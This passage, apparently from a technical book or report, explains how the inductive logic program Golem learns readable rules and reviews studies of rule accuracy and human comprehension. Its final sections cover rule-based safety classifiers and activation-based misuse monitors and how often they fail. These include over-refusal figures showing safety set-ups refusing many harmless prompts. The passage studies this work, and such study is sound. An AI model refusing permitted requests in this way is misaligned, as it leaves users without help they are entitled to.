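which covers all five positives. Three of the ten possible pairs give this clause. A sample of eight pairs leaves out only two, so Golem always finds it, and the clause is exactly the intended concept.

How much of the clause the user gets to see then depends on the negatives. Nicoletti and Monard ran Golem with a dozen different subsets of them:

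| Negatives supplied | Conditions that exclude them | Golem's rule: A is a scene if |
|---|---|---|
| none | none needed | (no conditions, so everything is a scene) |
| s10, s11 or s12, or all three | either half | a rectangle is on something |
| s13 without s14 | the square half | a square is to the left of something |
| s14 without s13 | the rectangle half | a rectangle is on something |
| s13 and s14 | both halves together | a rectangle is on something and a square is to the left of something |

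Scenes s10, s11 and s12 fail both halves of the concept. Either half alone excludes all three, so supplying all three gives no better rule than supplying one. Scene s13 has a rectangle on top and fails only the square half, while s14 has a square on the left and fails only the rectangle half. These two scenes are near misses, one for each half, and Golem returns the full rule only when the negatives include both. Eight of the 32 possible subsets of the five negatives do.

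The condition `on(A, B, C)` always stays when `rectangle(B)` does, because nothing else connects the rectangle to the scene.

The positives matter too. Suppose someone had supplied only s1, s2 and s3. All three have a square to the left of a triangle, so the clause would also contain `triangle(N)`. None of the five negatives has anything to the left of a triangle, so Golem could have excluded them all with

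`scene(A) :- left_of(A, B, C), triangle(C).`

This rule fits all the labels but has no condition about rectangles or squares. Adding s4, which has no triangle, removes the triangle condition before reduction begins. So to get the intended rule, someone has to supply positive examples that vary in every irrelevant feature and negative examples that each lack one relevant feature.

A single negative is sometimes enough. In another of Nicoletti and Monard's tasks, Golem learned what it means for one group of animals to be a kind of another, from twelve positive examples and one negative. The predicate `ako1` links a group to the one directly above it, and `ako` is the relation to learn:

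`ako(A, B) :- ako1(A, B).`

`ako(A, B) :- ako1(A, C), ako(C, B).`

The negative example is that a simian is a kind of feline. If Golem deleted `ako(C, B)` from the longer rule, the remaining condition would require only that A is directly below some group. This is true of simians, so the rule would cover the negative example. If Golem deleted `ako1(A, C)` instead, the rule would require only that something is a kind of B. Lions are a kind of feline, so the rule would again cover the negative example, and Golem therefore has to keep both conditions.

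The two rules are correct, but the background facts place primates directly below carnivores. Together with those facts, the rules imply that humans are carnivores. An auditor who read only the rules would not see this.

### Several rules for the same labels

Golem's rule for birds, "A is a bird if A has feathers", looks right. But only one of the nine negatives is about birds, namely the one that excludes the fish, so the labels hardly test it. The reduced clauses that Golem could have returned from the same examples are:

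| Class | Golem's rule | Other reductions that exclude the supplied negatives |
|---|---|---|
| mammal | gives milk | none |
| bird | has feathers | is warm-blooded; has no gills |
| reptile | has scales and no gills | gives no milk and has no gills; is cold-blooded and has no gills; lays eggs and has no gills |

The rule "A is a bird if A has no gills" would classify nine of the ten animals as birds. It still fits every label that Golem received, because nobody supplied `class(a1, bird)` or any similar fact as a negative example. The rule that egg-laying animals without gills are reptiles would also cover the birds, the amphibian and a3, the egg-laying mammal.

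Golem may have avoided these rules only because of the order of the facts in the background file. For both birds and reptiles, when it had a choice, it kept the condition whose predicate comes first in that file, where the facts about covering come before those about milk, blood and gills. In the scene task, when either half would do, it likewise kept the half that uses `on`, which comes before `left_of`. The labels give no reason to prefer feathers over gills. The trace does not show why Golem made these choices, so this explanation is an inference from a handful of cases.

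More negatives would help up to a point. Each of the ten animals belongs to one class and not to the other four, so a complete set would contain 40 negatives. With all 40, Golem's reptile rule would be the only possible reduction of its clause. The amphibian differs from the reptiles only in its covering, so the condition about scales would have to stay. For birds, two rules would remain:

`class(A, bird) :- has_covering(A, feathers).`

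`class(A, bird) :- homeothermic(A, t), milk(A, f).`

Under the lower rule, A is a bird if A is warm-blooded and gives no milk. Both rules cover a8 and a9 and none of the other animals, so no further label on these ten animals can distinguish the two rules. Distinguishing them requires a new animal, such as the opah, a warm-blooded fish that the lower rule would classify as a bird.

This is the usual situation in ILP. Muggleton and De Raedt note that with only positive examples, there is a single most general hypothesis, the bare head. Negative examples replace it with a set of most general hypotheses, and the learner needs a way to choose among them. One common approach, the minimum description length principle, is to choose the theory that minimises the total number of bits needed to write down both the theory and whatever it leaves unexplained. A preference for short rules would favour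 feathers over the two-condition rule. But "has feathers", "is warm-blooded" and "has no gills" are all one condition long, so length alone cannot rule out the absurd one.

### From a missing condition to a missing example

Negative-based reduction does have an advantage for an auditor. Suppose that the training data contain only the negatives s10, s11 and s12, so that Golem returns

`scene(A) :- on(A, B, C), rectangle(B).`

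A reader who knows the intended concept can see that the square is missing from the clause, and can work out that it is missing because no negative example had a rectangle on top. The examples lacked a scene with a rectangle on top and no square on the left, and s13 is such a scene.

Adding s13 brings in the correct condition about the square but removes the correct condition about the rectangle. In Nicoletti and Monard's run with s10 to s13, Golem returned only the square condition, because that condition alone excludes all four negatives. To get both conditions, the auditor has to read the new rule, notice that the rectangle is missing, and add s14 as well.

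The same reasoning applies to the invented rule that a prompt is harmful if it mentions a weapon. A reader may notice that the rule has no condition about the person's intent. The missing negative example is then a harmless prompt that mentions a weapon, such as the question about swords in a museum. Reduction doesn't help the reader see that the rule fails to cover the poison recipe. That failure comes from a missing positive example, and the reader has to notice that a whole rule is absent.

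The method also depends on the rule having a visible gap, and the feather rule has none. A reader would probably approve it and never learn that "has no gills" fits the labels equally well. This matters if the rules are meant to show what another classifier could have learned from the same labels, since that classifier may have learned a different pattern.

The user can look for the alternatives by reading the clause before reduction. For the birds, it also contains the conditions about milk, blood, eggs and gills. Each condition that Golem deleted is a property the two birds share that Golem did not need to exclude the negatives. The user can also withhold a predicate and run Golem again, since Golem lets the user declare which background predicates a rule may contain. Without `has_covering`, Golem would have to describe birds as warm-blooded or as lacking gills. Either rule would classify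 all four mammals as birds. A reader would notice this error at once, and adding negatives such as `class(a1, bird)` would fix it.

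## How accurate and how readable induced rules have been

In the early 1990s, researchers tested Golem on problems from biology and chemistry, where a wrong rule is harder to recognize than one that classifies mammals as birds. They compared its rules with statistical models. Controlled experiments on whether people can use learned rules came about 25 years later and used rules from newer programs.

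### Helices in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and parts of the chain coil into helices. Golem had to learn which positions in a chain lie in a helix. *Predicting protein secondary structure*, from Imperial College London, lists the facts Golem received. For example, `position(A, B, C)` means protein A has amino acid C at position B. Other facts connect as many as nine neighbouring positions and give each amino acid's size, charge, polarity and other properties. Each position has only one next position, so these facts fit Golem's determinacy requirement.

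*Modelling the structure and function of enzymes by machine learning* (Sternberg, Lewis and colleagues, 1992) reports that Golem's rules were 81% accurate on test proteins unrelated to those it had learned from. The task was easier than predicting the structure of an arbitrary protein, because all the proteins came from a class made mostly of helices and the rules only had to give a yes or no for each position.

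Neural networks are now the standard method for this problem. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the whole three-dimensional shape of many proteins, including the helices, about as accurately as laboratory methods measure it, so accuracy is no longer a reason to choose Golem's rules.

### Ranking drugs

Trimethoprim is an antibiotic that blocks dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that bacteria need to make DNA. Chemists have made many variants by attaching different groups at three positions on its molecular frame, and some block the enzyme better than others. In their 1992 study with pairs of drugs, Ross King and colleagues trained Golem on 44 variants and tested it on 11 more, alongside a linear regression. Sternberg and colleagues judged Golem's rules a better model than standard regression.

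The result of a test on 11 compounds depends a lot on chance. King, Sternberg and Srinivasan (1995), in *Relating Chemical Activity to Structure*, compared the methods on 55 pyrimidines, the same kind of compound. They split the compounds into five parts, trained each method on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set.

Imperial College London's *Discovering rules for the inhibition of E. Coli Dihydrofolate Reductase* describes data in which `struc(d55, cl, nh2, ch3)` means that drug 55 has chlorine at position 3, an amine group at position 4 and a methyl group at position 5. The example `great(d1, d2)` means that drug 1 blocks the enzyme more strongly than drug 2.

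Fifty-five drugs make 1,485 pairs. King and colleagues used 1,394 positive examples, presumably because the drugs in the other pairs were equally active, and the same number of negative ones. These totals overstate the amount of evidence because every pair comes from the same 55 drugs, so one bad measurement could spoil up to 54 comparisons. The same can happen with the preference pairs that developers use to train reward models.

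King and colleagues compared each method's predicted ranking of the drugs with the true one, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of compounds and d is the difference between a compound's predicted and true rank. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random rankings average 0. The team also ran the comparison on 186 triazines, anti-cancer drugs that block the same enzyme. These compounds gave 17,063 positive pairs, and this time the team split the compounds into six parts.

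| Compounds | Method | Mean rank correlation (standard deviation) | Size of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | Golem | 0.684 (0.107) | 9 clauses |
| Pyrimidines | Linear regression | 0.654 (0.104) | 7 variables |
| Pyrimidines | Decision tree | 0.499 (0.294) | 49 leaves |
| Triazines | Golem | 0.431 (0.166) | 7 clauses |
| Triazines | Linear regression | 0.446 (0.181) | 10 variables |
| Triazines | Decision tree | 0.532 (0.121) | 78 leaves |

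Golem scores highest on the pyrimidines and lowest on the triazines, but none of these differences is statistically significant. On the pyrimidines, Golem scores 0.03 higher than regression, while each method's score varied by about 0.1 between test parts.

The scores are easier to picture as errors in rank. Each pyrimidine test part had 11 compounds. Assuming no ties, a correlation of 0.684 means that a compound's predicted rank is typically about 2.5 places from its true rank (as a root mean square). The typical error is 2.6 places for regression, 3.2 for the decision tree and 4.5 for a random ranking. For the triazines, with 31 compounds in each part, all three methods were typically off by nine or ten places, compared with 12.6 for a random ranking.

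Neural networks of the period did no better than induced rules. *Quantitative structure-activity relationships by neural networks and inductive logic programming. II* (Hirst, King and Sternberg, 1994) compared networks, ILP and linear regression on the triazines and found no significant difference in their predictions. On the pyrimidines, networks and ILP both did somewhat better than regression, but not significantly. A chemist who chose the rules therefore gave up little or no accuracy, though the networks were small and the datasets contained 55 and 186 molecules.

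Golem's models were also much shorter than the trees, although a clause and a leaf are not the same unit. Each leaf of a decision tree holds the answer for one route through a series of yes-or-no tests, so 49 leaves are 49 routes. A Golem clause can have nine conditions. The regression equations were shorter than either, but King and colleagues found it hard to extract any meaningful chemical prediction from the one for triazines.

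### A drug rule in English

One of the rules that Golem learned about pyrimidines is, with its variables renamed,

`great(A, B) :- struc(A, P3, P4, P5), struc(B, Q3, Q4, h), h_donor(P3, h_don0), pi_acceptor(P3, pi_acc0), polar(P3, V), great0_polar(V), size(P3, S), less3_size(S), polar(P4, W).`

In English, drug A blocks the enzyme more strongly than drug B if three things are true:

- A's group at position 3 is polar, has a size below 3, and has a value of 0 both as a hydrogen-bond donor and as a pi-acceptor (a measure of how readily it takes up certain electrons).
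- A has some group other than hydrogen at position 4.
- B has only hydrogen at position 5.

Translating the clause requires some knowledge of the data file. Its last condition, `polar(P4, W)`, literally requires only that the group at position 4 has some polarity value. King and colleagues translate it as "not hydrogen", presumably because the background facts give no polarity for hydrogen. A reader who knew chemistry but not the data file could easily think it means that the group must be polar.

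King and colleagues deduced from the rules that positions 3 and 5 of the drug are partly buried in a water-repelling part of the enzyme. Crystals of the enzyme together with pyrimidines confirmed this. Golem's data covered only which drugs worked better and what chemical groups they carried, so this is good evidence that its rules captured real chemistry.

The triazine rules were just as readable. They implied, for example, that a good drug has a group at position 4 connected to a phenyl ring with a polarity of 1. But nobody had yet crystallised the enzyme with a triazine, so King and colleagues could not check these rules against a crystal structure, which is how they had confirmed the pyrimidine rules.

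A careful reader can find one problem in the pyrimidine rule without crystal structures or any knowledge of chemistry, but has to think of swapping drugs A and B. If both drugs meet the conditions on positions 3 and 4, and both have only hydrogen at position 5, the rule ranks each drug above the other, because it never compares the two on any property.

The readability claims in these studies come from the people who built or used the system. Imperial College London's *Learning rules for comparing drug activities* calls the rules "easy to understand" and more accurate than statistical correlations. The 1995 results do not support the accuracy claim, at least for pyrimidines and triazines. King and colleagues call their own judgement of understandability subjective, and they did not run an experiment in which other chemists read the rules.

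### Molecules without a common frame

The data on pyrimidines and triazines also fit easily into ordinary tables. *Theories for mutagenicity* (Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues, 1996) calls the rules from the original drug study "largely propositional", meaning that they barely used relations between objects.

King and colleagues then studied variants of tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, whose attached groups are more complicated. A table that could express everything Golem could express would have needed 2,575 columns. They considered more than 1,000 infeasible, so they ran only Golem. Present-day learners can easily handle a table of that size. Golem's rules led to a proposed compound that might be less toxic than tacrine, but King and colleagues knew of no laboratory test of it.

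Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to predict which of 230 compounds with no common frame cause mutations. They described each molecule by its atoms and bonds. Such facts are not determinate, so the team replaced Golem with Progol, a later Muggleton program that can use them. Chemists had already divided the compounds into 188 that a regression could handle and 42 that it could not.

| Method | Accuracy on the 188 | Accuracy on the 42 |
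|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner class | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Linear regression | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Decision tree | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Progol with atoms and bonds | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Progol with rings and chemical groups as well | 0.88 | 0.83 |

On the 42 difficult compounds, Progol's accuracy was 0.14 higher than the neural network's, a difference of six compounds. The network did no better than guessing. But the decision tree did as well as Progol, so the advantage did not come from logical rules as such.

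The two rows for Progol show how much its accuracy depends on background knowledge. On the 188 compounds, Progol did significantly worse than every other method when it had only atoms and bonds. It caught up when Srinivasan and colleagues kept the labels and the learning program the same but added definitions of general chemical ideas, such as a methyl group or an aromatic ring.

King and colleagues also describe what the two successful methods learned from the 42 compounds. Progol produced a single clause, which identified a particular arrangement of bonded atoms as a cause of mutations, apparently one chemists had not known about. The decision tree had a single test, which classifies a compound as active if its hydrophobicity (how strongly it avoids water) is below 1.195. Both were right about 83% of the time. A person can read either model in a few seconds, but they are completely different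 explanations of why a compound is dangerous, and their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

The methods also made many of the same mistakes. Regression, the network, the tree and the better version of Progol all classified 153 of the 188 compounds correctly, and all misclassified nine. If each had erred independently about 11% of the time, the chance of even one compound being misclassified by all four would have been about 3%. This is some evidence for the idea behind the pneumonia project, that models trained on the same records share faults. The models could still have made those errors for different reasons, and how closely a rule set matches a particular network, called its fidelity, has to be measured separately.

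### Applying a correct rule

In 1988, Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed that a machine learner should count as "ultra-strong" only if it could teach people what it had learned, so that they performed better than they would after studying the training data alone. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) turned this criterion into an experiment. It defines a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly.

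They first tested 78 cognitive science students, who all knew some Prolog, the language in which ILP rules are usually written. The students read four small programs, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each program called its relation `p`, and some students saw versions that also replaced `father` and `mother` with meaningless names. The students answered seven questions about each program and tried to name the relation that `p` stood for.

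| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score out of 7 | Students who named it wrongly | Their mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

The remaining students gave no name. Students who could name a program scored higher, and Muggleton and colleagues treat this as a sign of understanding. The students who gave wrong names are more interesting for an auditor. Forty-six of the 78 misnamed the grandfather program, yet they answered more than five of the seven questions correctly on average. Many wrong names for the grandparent program were too narrow, such as "grandfather". People can evidently follow a rule's steps fairly well while being mistaken about which concept it defines, and an auditor has to compare that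 concept with the intended one.

Meaningful names made the rules easier to understand. Shorter programs helped less than the team had expected. Without a separate predicate for "parent", the great-grandparent program needs eight clauses, one for each combination of mothers and fathers. With that predicate it needs three, two of which define "parent". The shorter program produced only a marginal improvement (p = 0.09), and only when the names were meaningless and the students answered the questions before naming the program. Golem cannot create such a predicate, so it would need all eight clauses unless someone had supplied "parent" as background knowledge.

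The second experiment tested Michie's criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry problem and gave it to 43 students. Twenty-two first tried to work out the rule from labelled examples, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on new cases. Their average rose to 5.24 after they read the rules that Metagol, an ILP program, had learned from the same examples.

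Practice does not explain most of this gain, because a second group of 21 students, who saw the rules without trying the problem first, averaged 4.33. But part of the gain may have come from students being more willing to answer. If this test followed the format of the first experiment, five of its seven questions had yes-or-no answers, and guessing on those alone would average 2.5. The 1.76 average is lower than that, so many students probably left questions blank or said they didn't know.

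In both experiments, the students had to apply correct rules. A student who perfectly applied a faulty rule would have reproduced its faults.

The layout of the rules also affects how well people understand them. Muggleton and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec that compared decision lists, in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, with decision sets, in which each rule applies independently. People were about three times as accurate at describing a class in words when they read a decision set. Golem's clauses also apply independently, since an example belongs to the concept if any one of them covers it.

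### Explanations that made people worse

A correct rule can also be too complicated to help. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested this with a disguised version of noughts and crosses called the Island Game. Players take turns claiming nine territories and win by holding three on one island or three with the same resource. An ILP program had learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves.

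The rule for winning in two is short. It requires a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. A pair is two of the three places in a winning line, with the third still free. The rule for winning in three requires a move that creates exactly one pair, followed by a reply that leaves you with no pairs but in a position you can win in two.

The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Half practised on labelled positions, while the other half also saw explanations in words and pictures, which Ai and colleagues had based on the learned rules. On a second test, the explanations made people better at winning in two moves (p = 0.028), made no difference to winning in one, and made them worse at winning in three (p = 0.005).

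Ai and colleagues explain the harm by the number of possible rules that a learner has to search through. They estimate this number as

B = mⁿ p^((1+j)n)

where m is the number of clause patterns, p the number of predicates, j the most conditions a clause may have, and n the number of clauses. In the Island Game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are 1,024 possible programs with two clauses and about a million with four. The rule for winning in three has seven clauses when written out in full, which makes about 34 billion.

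Participants' descriptions of their strategies suggested a limit of about two clauses for people recruited online and four for a small group of students. This is consistent with the harm from the seven-clause rule, but both findings come from the same experiment, so the estimate still needs to be tested on new people and new rules. The main result also warrants caution because three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on undergraduates, schoolchildren and people recruited online, showed no consistent effect of explanations in either direction.

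Golem's drug rule would need eight clauses if each could have only two conditions, which is more than the harmful game rule. That comparison probably exaggerates how hard the drug rule is to use, because a chemist can check its conditions one at a time, whereas a player has to keep a move, a reply and another move in mind at once.

Longer rules may be easier to understand when people learn them in a suitable order. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) found in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* that people understood some concepts better when they learned a simpler one first, and that explanations of the earlier concept could improve understanding of the later one. An auditor might start with the shortest rules, or with the definitions that the others depend on.

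### Noticing a mistake

The best evidence on whether people catch a readable model's mistakes comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that was a weighted sum of features, not a set of rules. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only the predicted price. Some versions used two features and others eight, but every version gave the same prediction for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the team presented the model.

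In the first experiment, people who saw a two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict, so by that measure they understood it. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights.

The team also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not see them (p = 0.003). The second experiment gave the same result with prices a tenth as high, which are typical of the United States as a whole.

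In the third experiment the difference disappeared. The participants had written down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, which may have made them look at each apartment more carefully. The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model's mistake less. With the warning, both groups corrected it more, and the difference between them was no longer significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably overloaded people with information, so they overlooked what was odd about the apartment.

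This kind of warning is less useful in an audit, because someone has to know which case is odd before flagging it. Writing down an answer first is easier to adopt. An auditor could label a set of difficult prompts before reading a classifier's rules, then compare the labels with the rules.

These participants also had a different task from an auditor's. They judged one price at a time, with the model's prediction in front of them, and nobody asked them to study the model and work out where it would fail. The researchers did that when they designed the experiment. They saw from the weights that the model would put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, so they invented the three-bathroom apartment to exploit it. They write that this would have been harder with a model whose workings they could not see.

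This is the same step as reading a Golem rule, noticing a missing condition and writing the negative example that would restore it. But it is one success, by experts who had built the model and knew what a normal apartment looks like. None of these experiments measured how often other people succeed at it. Measuring this would require giving readers sets of induced rules with known faults, then counting the faults they find and the sound rules they wrongly reject.

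## How text becomes facts that rules can use

The animals, scenes and drugs in Golem's tasks came with facts already written down. A safety dataset instead consists of prompts and responses with labels such as harmful and harmless. Golem cannot process prose, so somebody must first describe each text in predicates. Golem cannot add new predicates, as Nicoletti and Monard note, so its rules can use only those the user supplied.

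### Describing a response

Take the response "I'm sorry, but I can't help you build a bomb" and call it r1. A user who wants Golem to learn `unsafe(R)` might record

`refuses(r1).`

`mentions_weapon(r1).`

and leave out `gives_instructions(r1)`, because it is false. Before writing these two lines, the user has to choose the predicates and define each one closely enough that two people would apply it the same way. Does a response refuse if it declines and then gives half the answer anyway? Golem will treat either decision as a fact. The user then has to make the decision for every predicate and every text, so 1,000 responses and 16 predicates need 16,000 decisions. Each predicate that the user thinks of later adds another 1,000.

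### Many words for one variable

The user could try to avoid choosing by recording every word of every response, as in `mentions(r1, bomb)`, and adding general knowledge such as `weapon(bomb)`. Golem would then have the material for

`unsafe(R) :- mentions(R, W), weapon(W).`

But a response mentions many words, so this rule is not determinate, and Golem excludes it just as it excluded the train rule.

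Lifting the restriction would make clauses too long again. If each of 1,000 responses contains 100 different words, there are 100,000 `mentions` facts, and the rlgg of two examples can have 100,000², or ten billion, conditions before any are deleted.

There are a few ways around this, none of them very good. A condition with a fixed word, such as `mentions(R, bomb)`, is determinate because it introduces no new variable. But the user would then get a separate clause for each weapon and none for weapons missing from the training texts. Another option is to record the words in order, which is determinate because each word has only one next word. But with Golem's default depth limit of 2, a rule could then reach no further than the second word of the response.

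The practical solution is to supply `mentions_weapon(R)` directly, but the user then has to suspect that weapons matter before Golem runs. A user who thinks of weapons but forgets poisons will never get a rule about poisons. If no other predicate separates the poison recipes from the harmless responses, Golem lists the recipes as bare facts, as it did with the fish and the amphibian, and an auditor can see that something is missing. But if the recipes happen to be longer than the harmless responses and the user has supplied a predicate for length, Golem can return "a response is unsafe if it is long", which fits the labels and hides the missing poison predicate.

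### Asking a language model for the vocabulary

A language model may suggest predicates that the user has missed. In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, Yang, Wu and Yue (2025) had one model draft a vocabulary from a few sample texts and another review it for gaps and duplicates, for up to five rounds. A third step translated each text into logical facts. An ILP program called MaxSynth then learned rules from the facts, balancing rule length against the number of errors.

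They tested this on two synthetic tasks. Each dataset had 100 texts, with about a tenth of the training labels deliberately flipped. One task was to decide whether a shoe suits business occasions, and the other came from Zendo, a game about arrangements of coloured pieces. Depending on the language model, accuracy was about 88% on shoes and 77% to 81% on Zendo. A rival method, in which a language model writes rules as program code, reached 95% to 98% on shoes but only 47% to 60% on Zendo, where the rules involve relations between pieces.

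Under one rule that MaxSynth learned for Zendo, a scene qualifies if it contains a small blue piece that touches a red one. Golem could not have learned this rule, because a scene has several pieces.

Translating these texts was easy because the team had generated them by putting known facts into sentence templates. Yang, Wu and Yue say they have not yet tested the method on richer real-world text. A learned rule can also omit conditions that the vocabulary is able to express. In one of their examples, the learned rule classifies a shoe as suitable for business if it is expensive and formal. The rule used to assign the labels also required black leather, and the vocabulary included `black` and `leather`, but the learned rule would accept an expensive, formal shoe in red canvas.

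*ADVENT* (2026) also has a language model invent predicates, then runs each one on some of the examples to see whether it generalises as intended. In early trials, the model often made syntax errors in logic programs or invented predicates too specific to be useful. ADVENT starts from structured data, so it does not have to interpret prose.

### Tests that run on the text

Each predicate needs a method for deciding which texts it applies to. The method that needs the least compute is a short program that takes the text and returns yes or no. People can write these programs by hand, and a system called UNMASK generates them. For example, a program can count a response as a refusal if it begins with "I'm sorry", "as an AI" or "I cannot". The program always gives the same answer for the same text, and anyone who reads code can see why. But it checks only the opening words, so it would wrongly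 count "I'm sorry to hear about your dog" as a refusal.

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The team ran a chat model, alone and with three kinds of safeguard, on the 450 prompts in XSTest. Of those prompts, 250 are safe, though some of them sound dangerous, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" The team then scored the same saved responses twice, once with a pattern test and once with a separate language model that judged their meaning.

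| Set-up | Safe prompts refused, by pattern test | Safe prompts refused, by language model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| With a second model as judge | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| With PL-Guard | 34.0% | 14.4% |
| With a safety policy in the prompt | 98.8% | 33.2% |

Both methods put the four set-ups in the same order, so a crude test may be good enough for comparing systems. It is much less reliable for individual responses. For the chat model alone, the pattern test counted 35 refusals and the language model counted five. If the language model was right, at least 30 of the 35 `refuses` facts would have been false. (The language model can be wrong too, and the team treats its labels as estimates.)

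### Conditions in ordinary language

A language model can also judge conditions that nobody knows how to program. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, use one both to propose the conditions and to apply them:

1. The model reads 20 labelled texts and proposes five rules in English, such as "headlines that frame content as a surprising outcome provoke curiosity".
2. It applies each rule to every training text and answers +1 or −1 for the two classes, or 0 if the rule does not apply.
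3. Logistic regression learns a weight for each rule from the labels.
4. The model sees the 20 texts with the largest errors and proposes more rules. The process repeats until accuracy stops improving, with at most ten rules kept.

If zⱼ is the answer for rule j, βⱼ is its weight and b is a constant, the probability of the positive class is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ βⱼzⱼ)).

RLIE learns its rules from labelled data, as Golem does, but other rules can outvote any one of them. Determinacy is not an issue, because each rule is about the text as a whole.

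The team tested RLIE on six tasks, none of which was about safety. Compared with asking the same language model for the answer directly, RLIE raised accuracy from 54% to 71% on detecting fake reviews and from 65% to 82% on detecting signs of mental stress. It gained only about two percentage points on predicting retweets and the impact of scientific papers. The regression was useful, since accuracy fell on all six tasks when the team gave the language model the finished rules and let it decide instead.

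RLIE ended with three rules for predicting which headlines attract readers, with weights of 0.039 for surprise, 0.005 for relatability and 0 for urgency. If the constant b is close to zero, the surprise rule decides every case to which it applies. A reader can see from the weights that the classifier depends almost entirely on one question, but cannot see how the language model answers it.

All this judging takes a lot of computation. RLIE used an average of 12.23 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per task, or about 30,000 per text with the usual 200 training and 200 validation texts.

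PL-Guard also has a language model judge its conditions, but it uses probabilities. For each predicate, the model compares how likely it is to answer "True" or "False" about a prompt and its response. A logic program combines the results, and the chat model revises its response if a rule's probability is above 0.5. People wrote these rules with help from GPT-5.5. PL-Guard cut harmful answers to unsafe prompts from 22.0% to 0.5%, but it also led to the extra refusals in the table above.

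### Concepts inside the model

A third source is the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. These may reveal what a conversation is about even when its wording is disguised.

*LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts in a small Llama model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of its 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to study. Among those, 134 responded to meaningful content, and the rest mostly responded to punctuation, common words or stock phrases. Each of the 134 became a predicate that is true when the feature's activation exceeds a threshold.

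The researchers wrote five kinds of blocking rule by hand and searched for the best settings. The most successful rule blocks a prompt if at least eight of the 134 features fire on the same token. It caught 78.8% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 21.6% of safe ones. These figures are probably optimistic because they come from the best of many settings. Llama Guard, a standard safety classifier, caught 39.2% of harmful prompts and blocked no safe ones.

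This rule fits in one sentence, but it is hardly readable. Any eight of the 134 features will trigger it, and there are about two trillion ways to choose eight. The features don't have clear meanings either. Every one responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 responded to "illegal and dangerous activities".

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) start from the concepts instead. They define 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust and taxation, and prepare about 300 short texts for each. They ask the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and train a small neural network to recognise the resulting activations. Rules then combine the elements. The phishing rule requires that the model is creating content and that at least one of three other elements is present: telling someone to click on something, telling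 someone to provide something, or personal information.

GAVEL's balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on harmful and harmless conversations, averaged 0.96 across nine kinds of misuse, compared with 0.92 for a network that learned each kind of misuse as a whole. GAVEL's false alarm rate was close to zero in this comparison, but in another test in the same paper it was 14% for online shopping scams and 9% for racism. On ordinary conversations, the rate was 0.8% in one collection and 8.8% in another. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the misuse conversations, so real misuse may be harder to detect. Monitoring adds less than 1% to the model's running time.

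Only two of these systems learn their rules from labelled examples:

| System | What it examines | What it returns for each condition | Where the rules come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Wu and Yue | Text | A logical fact, or none | MaxSynth learns them from labels |
| RLIE | Text | +1, 0 or −1 | A language model proposes them and regression learns the weights from labels |
| PL-Guard | Prompt and response | A probability | People write them with a language model's help |
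| LLMSymGuard | Activations | Yes or no | Researchers write them and search for thresholds |
| GAVEL | Activations | Yes or no | People write them, or a language model drafts them from a description |

The results for the last three therefore show that rules over such predicates can screen conversations. They are not evidence that a program like Golem would find good rules. Golem could take the predicates' yes-or-no outputs as facts, but none of these teams tried that.

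### When a neural model decides the facts

All these methods except the pattern tests rely on an opaque neural model to decide whether a condition holds. A reader can see how a rule containing `refuses(R)` produces a label without knowing why the model classified a particular response as a refusal.

GAVEL's rule for election propaganda requires only that the model is creating content and that the topic is electoral politics. Taken literally, this covers a neutral newspaper article about an election. Yet the rule flagged only 2% of 500 harmless conversations on related subjects. Few of them may have involved writing an article, or the detector may respond to something narrower than the name "electoral politics" suggests, and we can't tell which from the rule alone.

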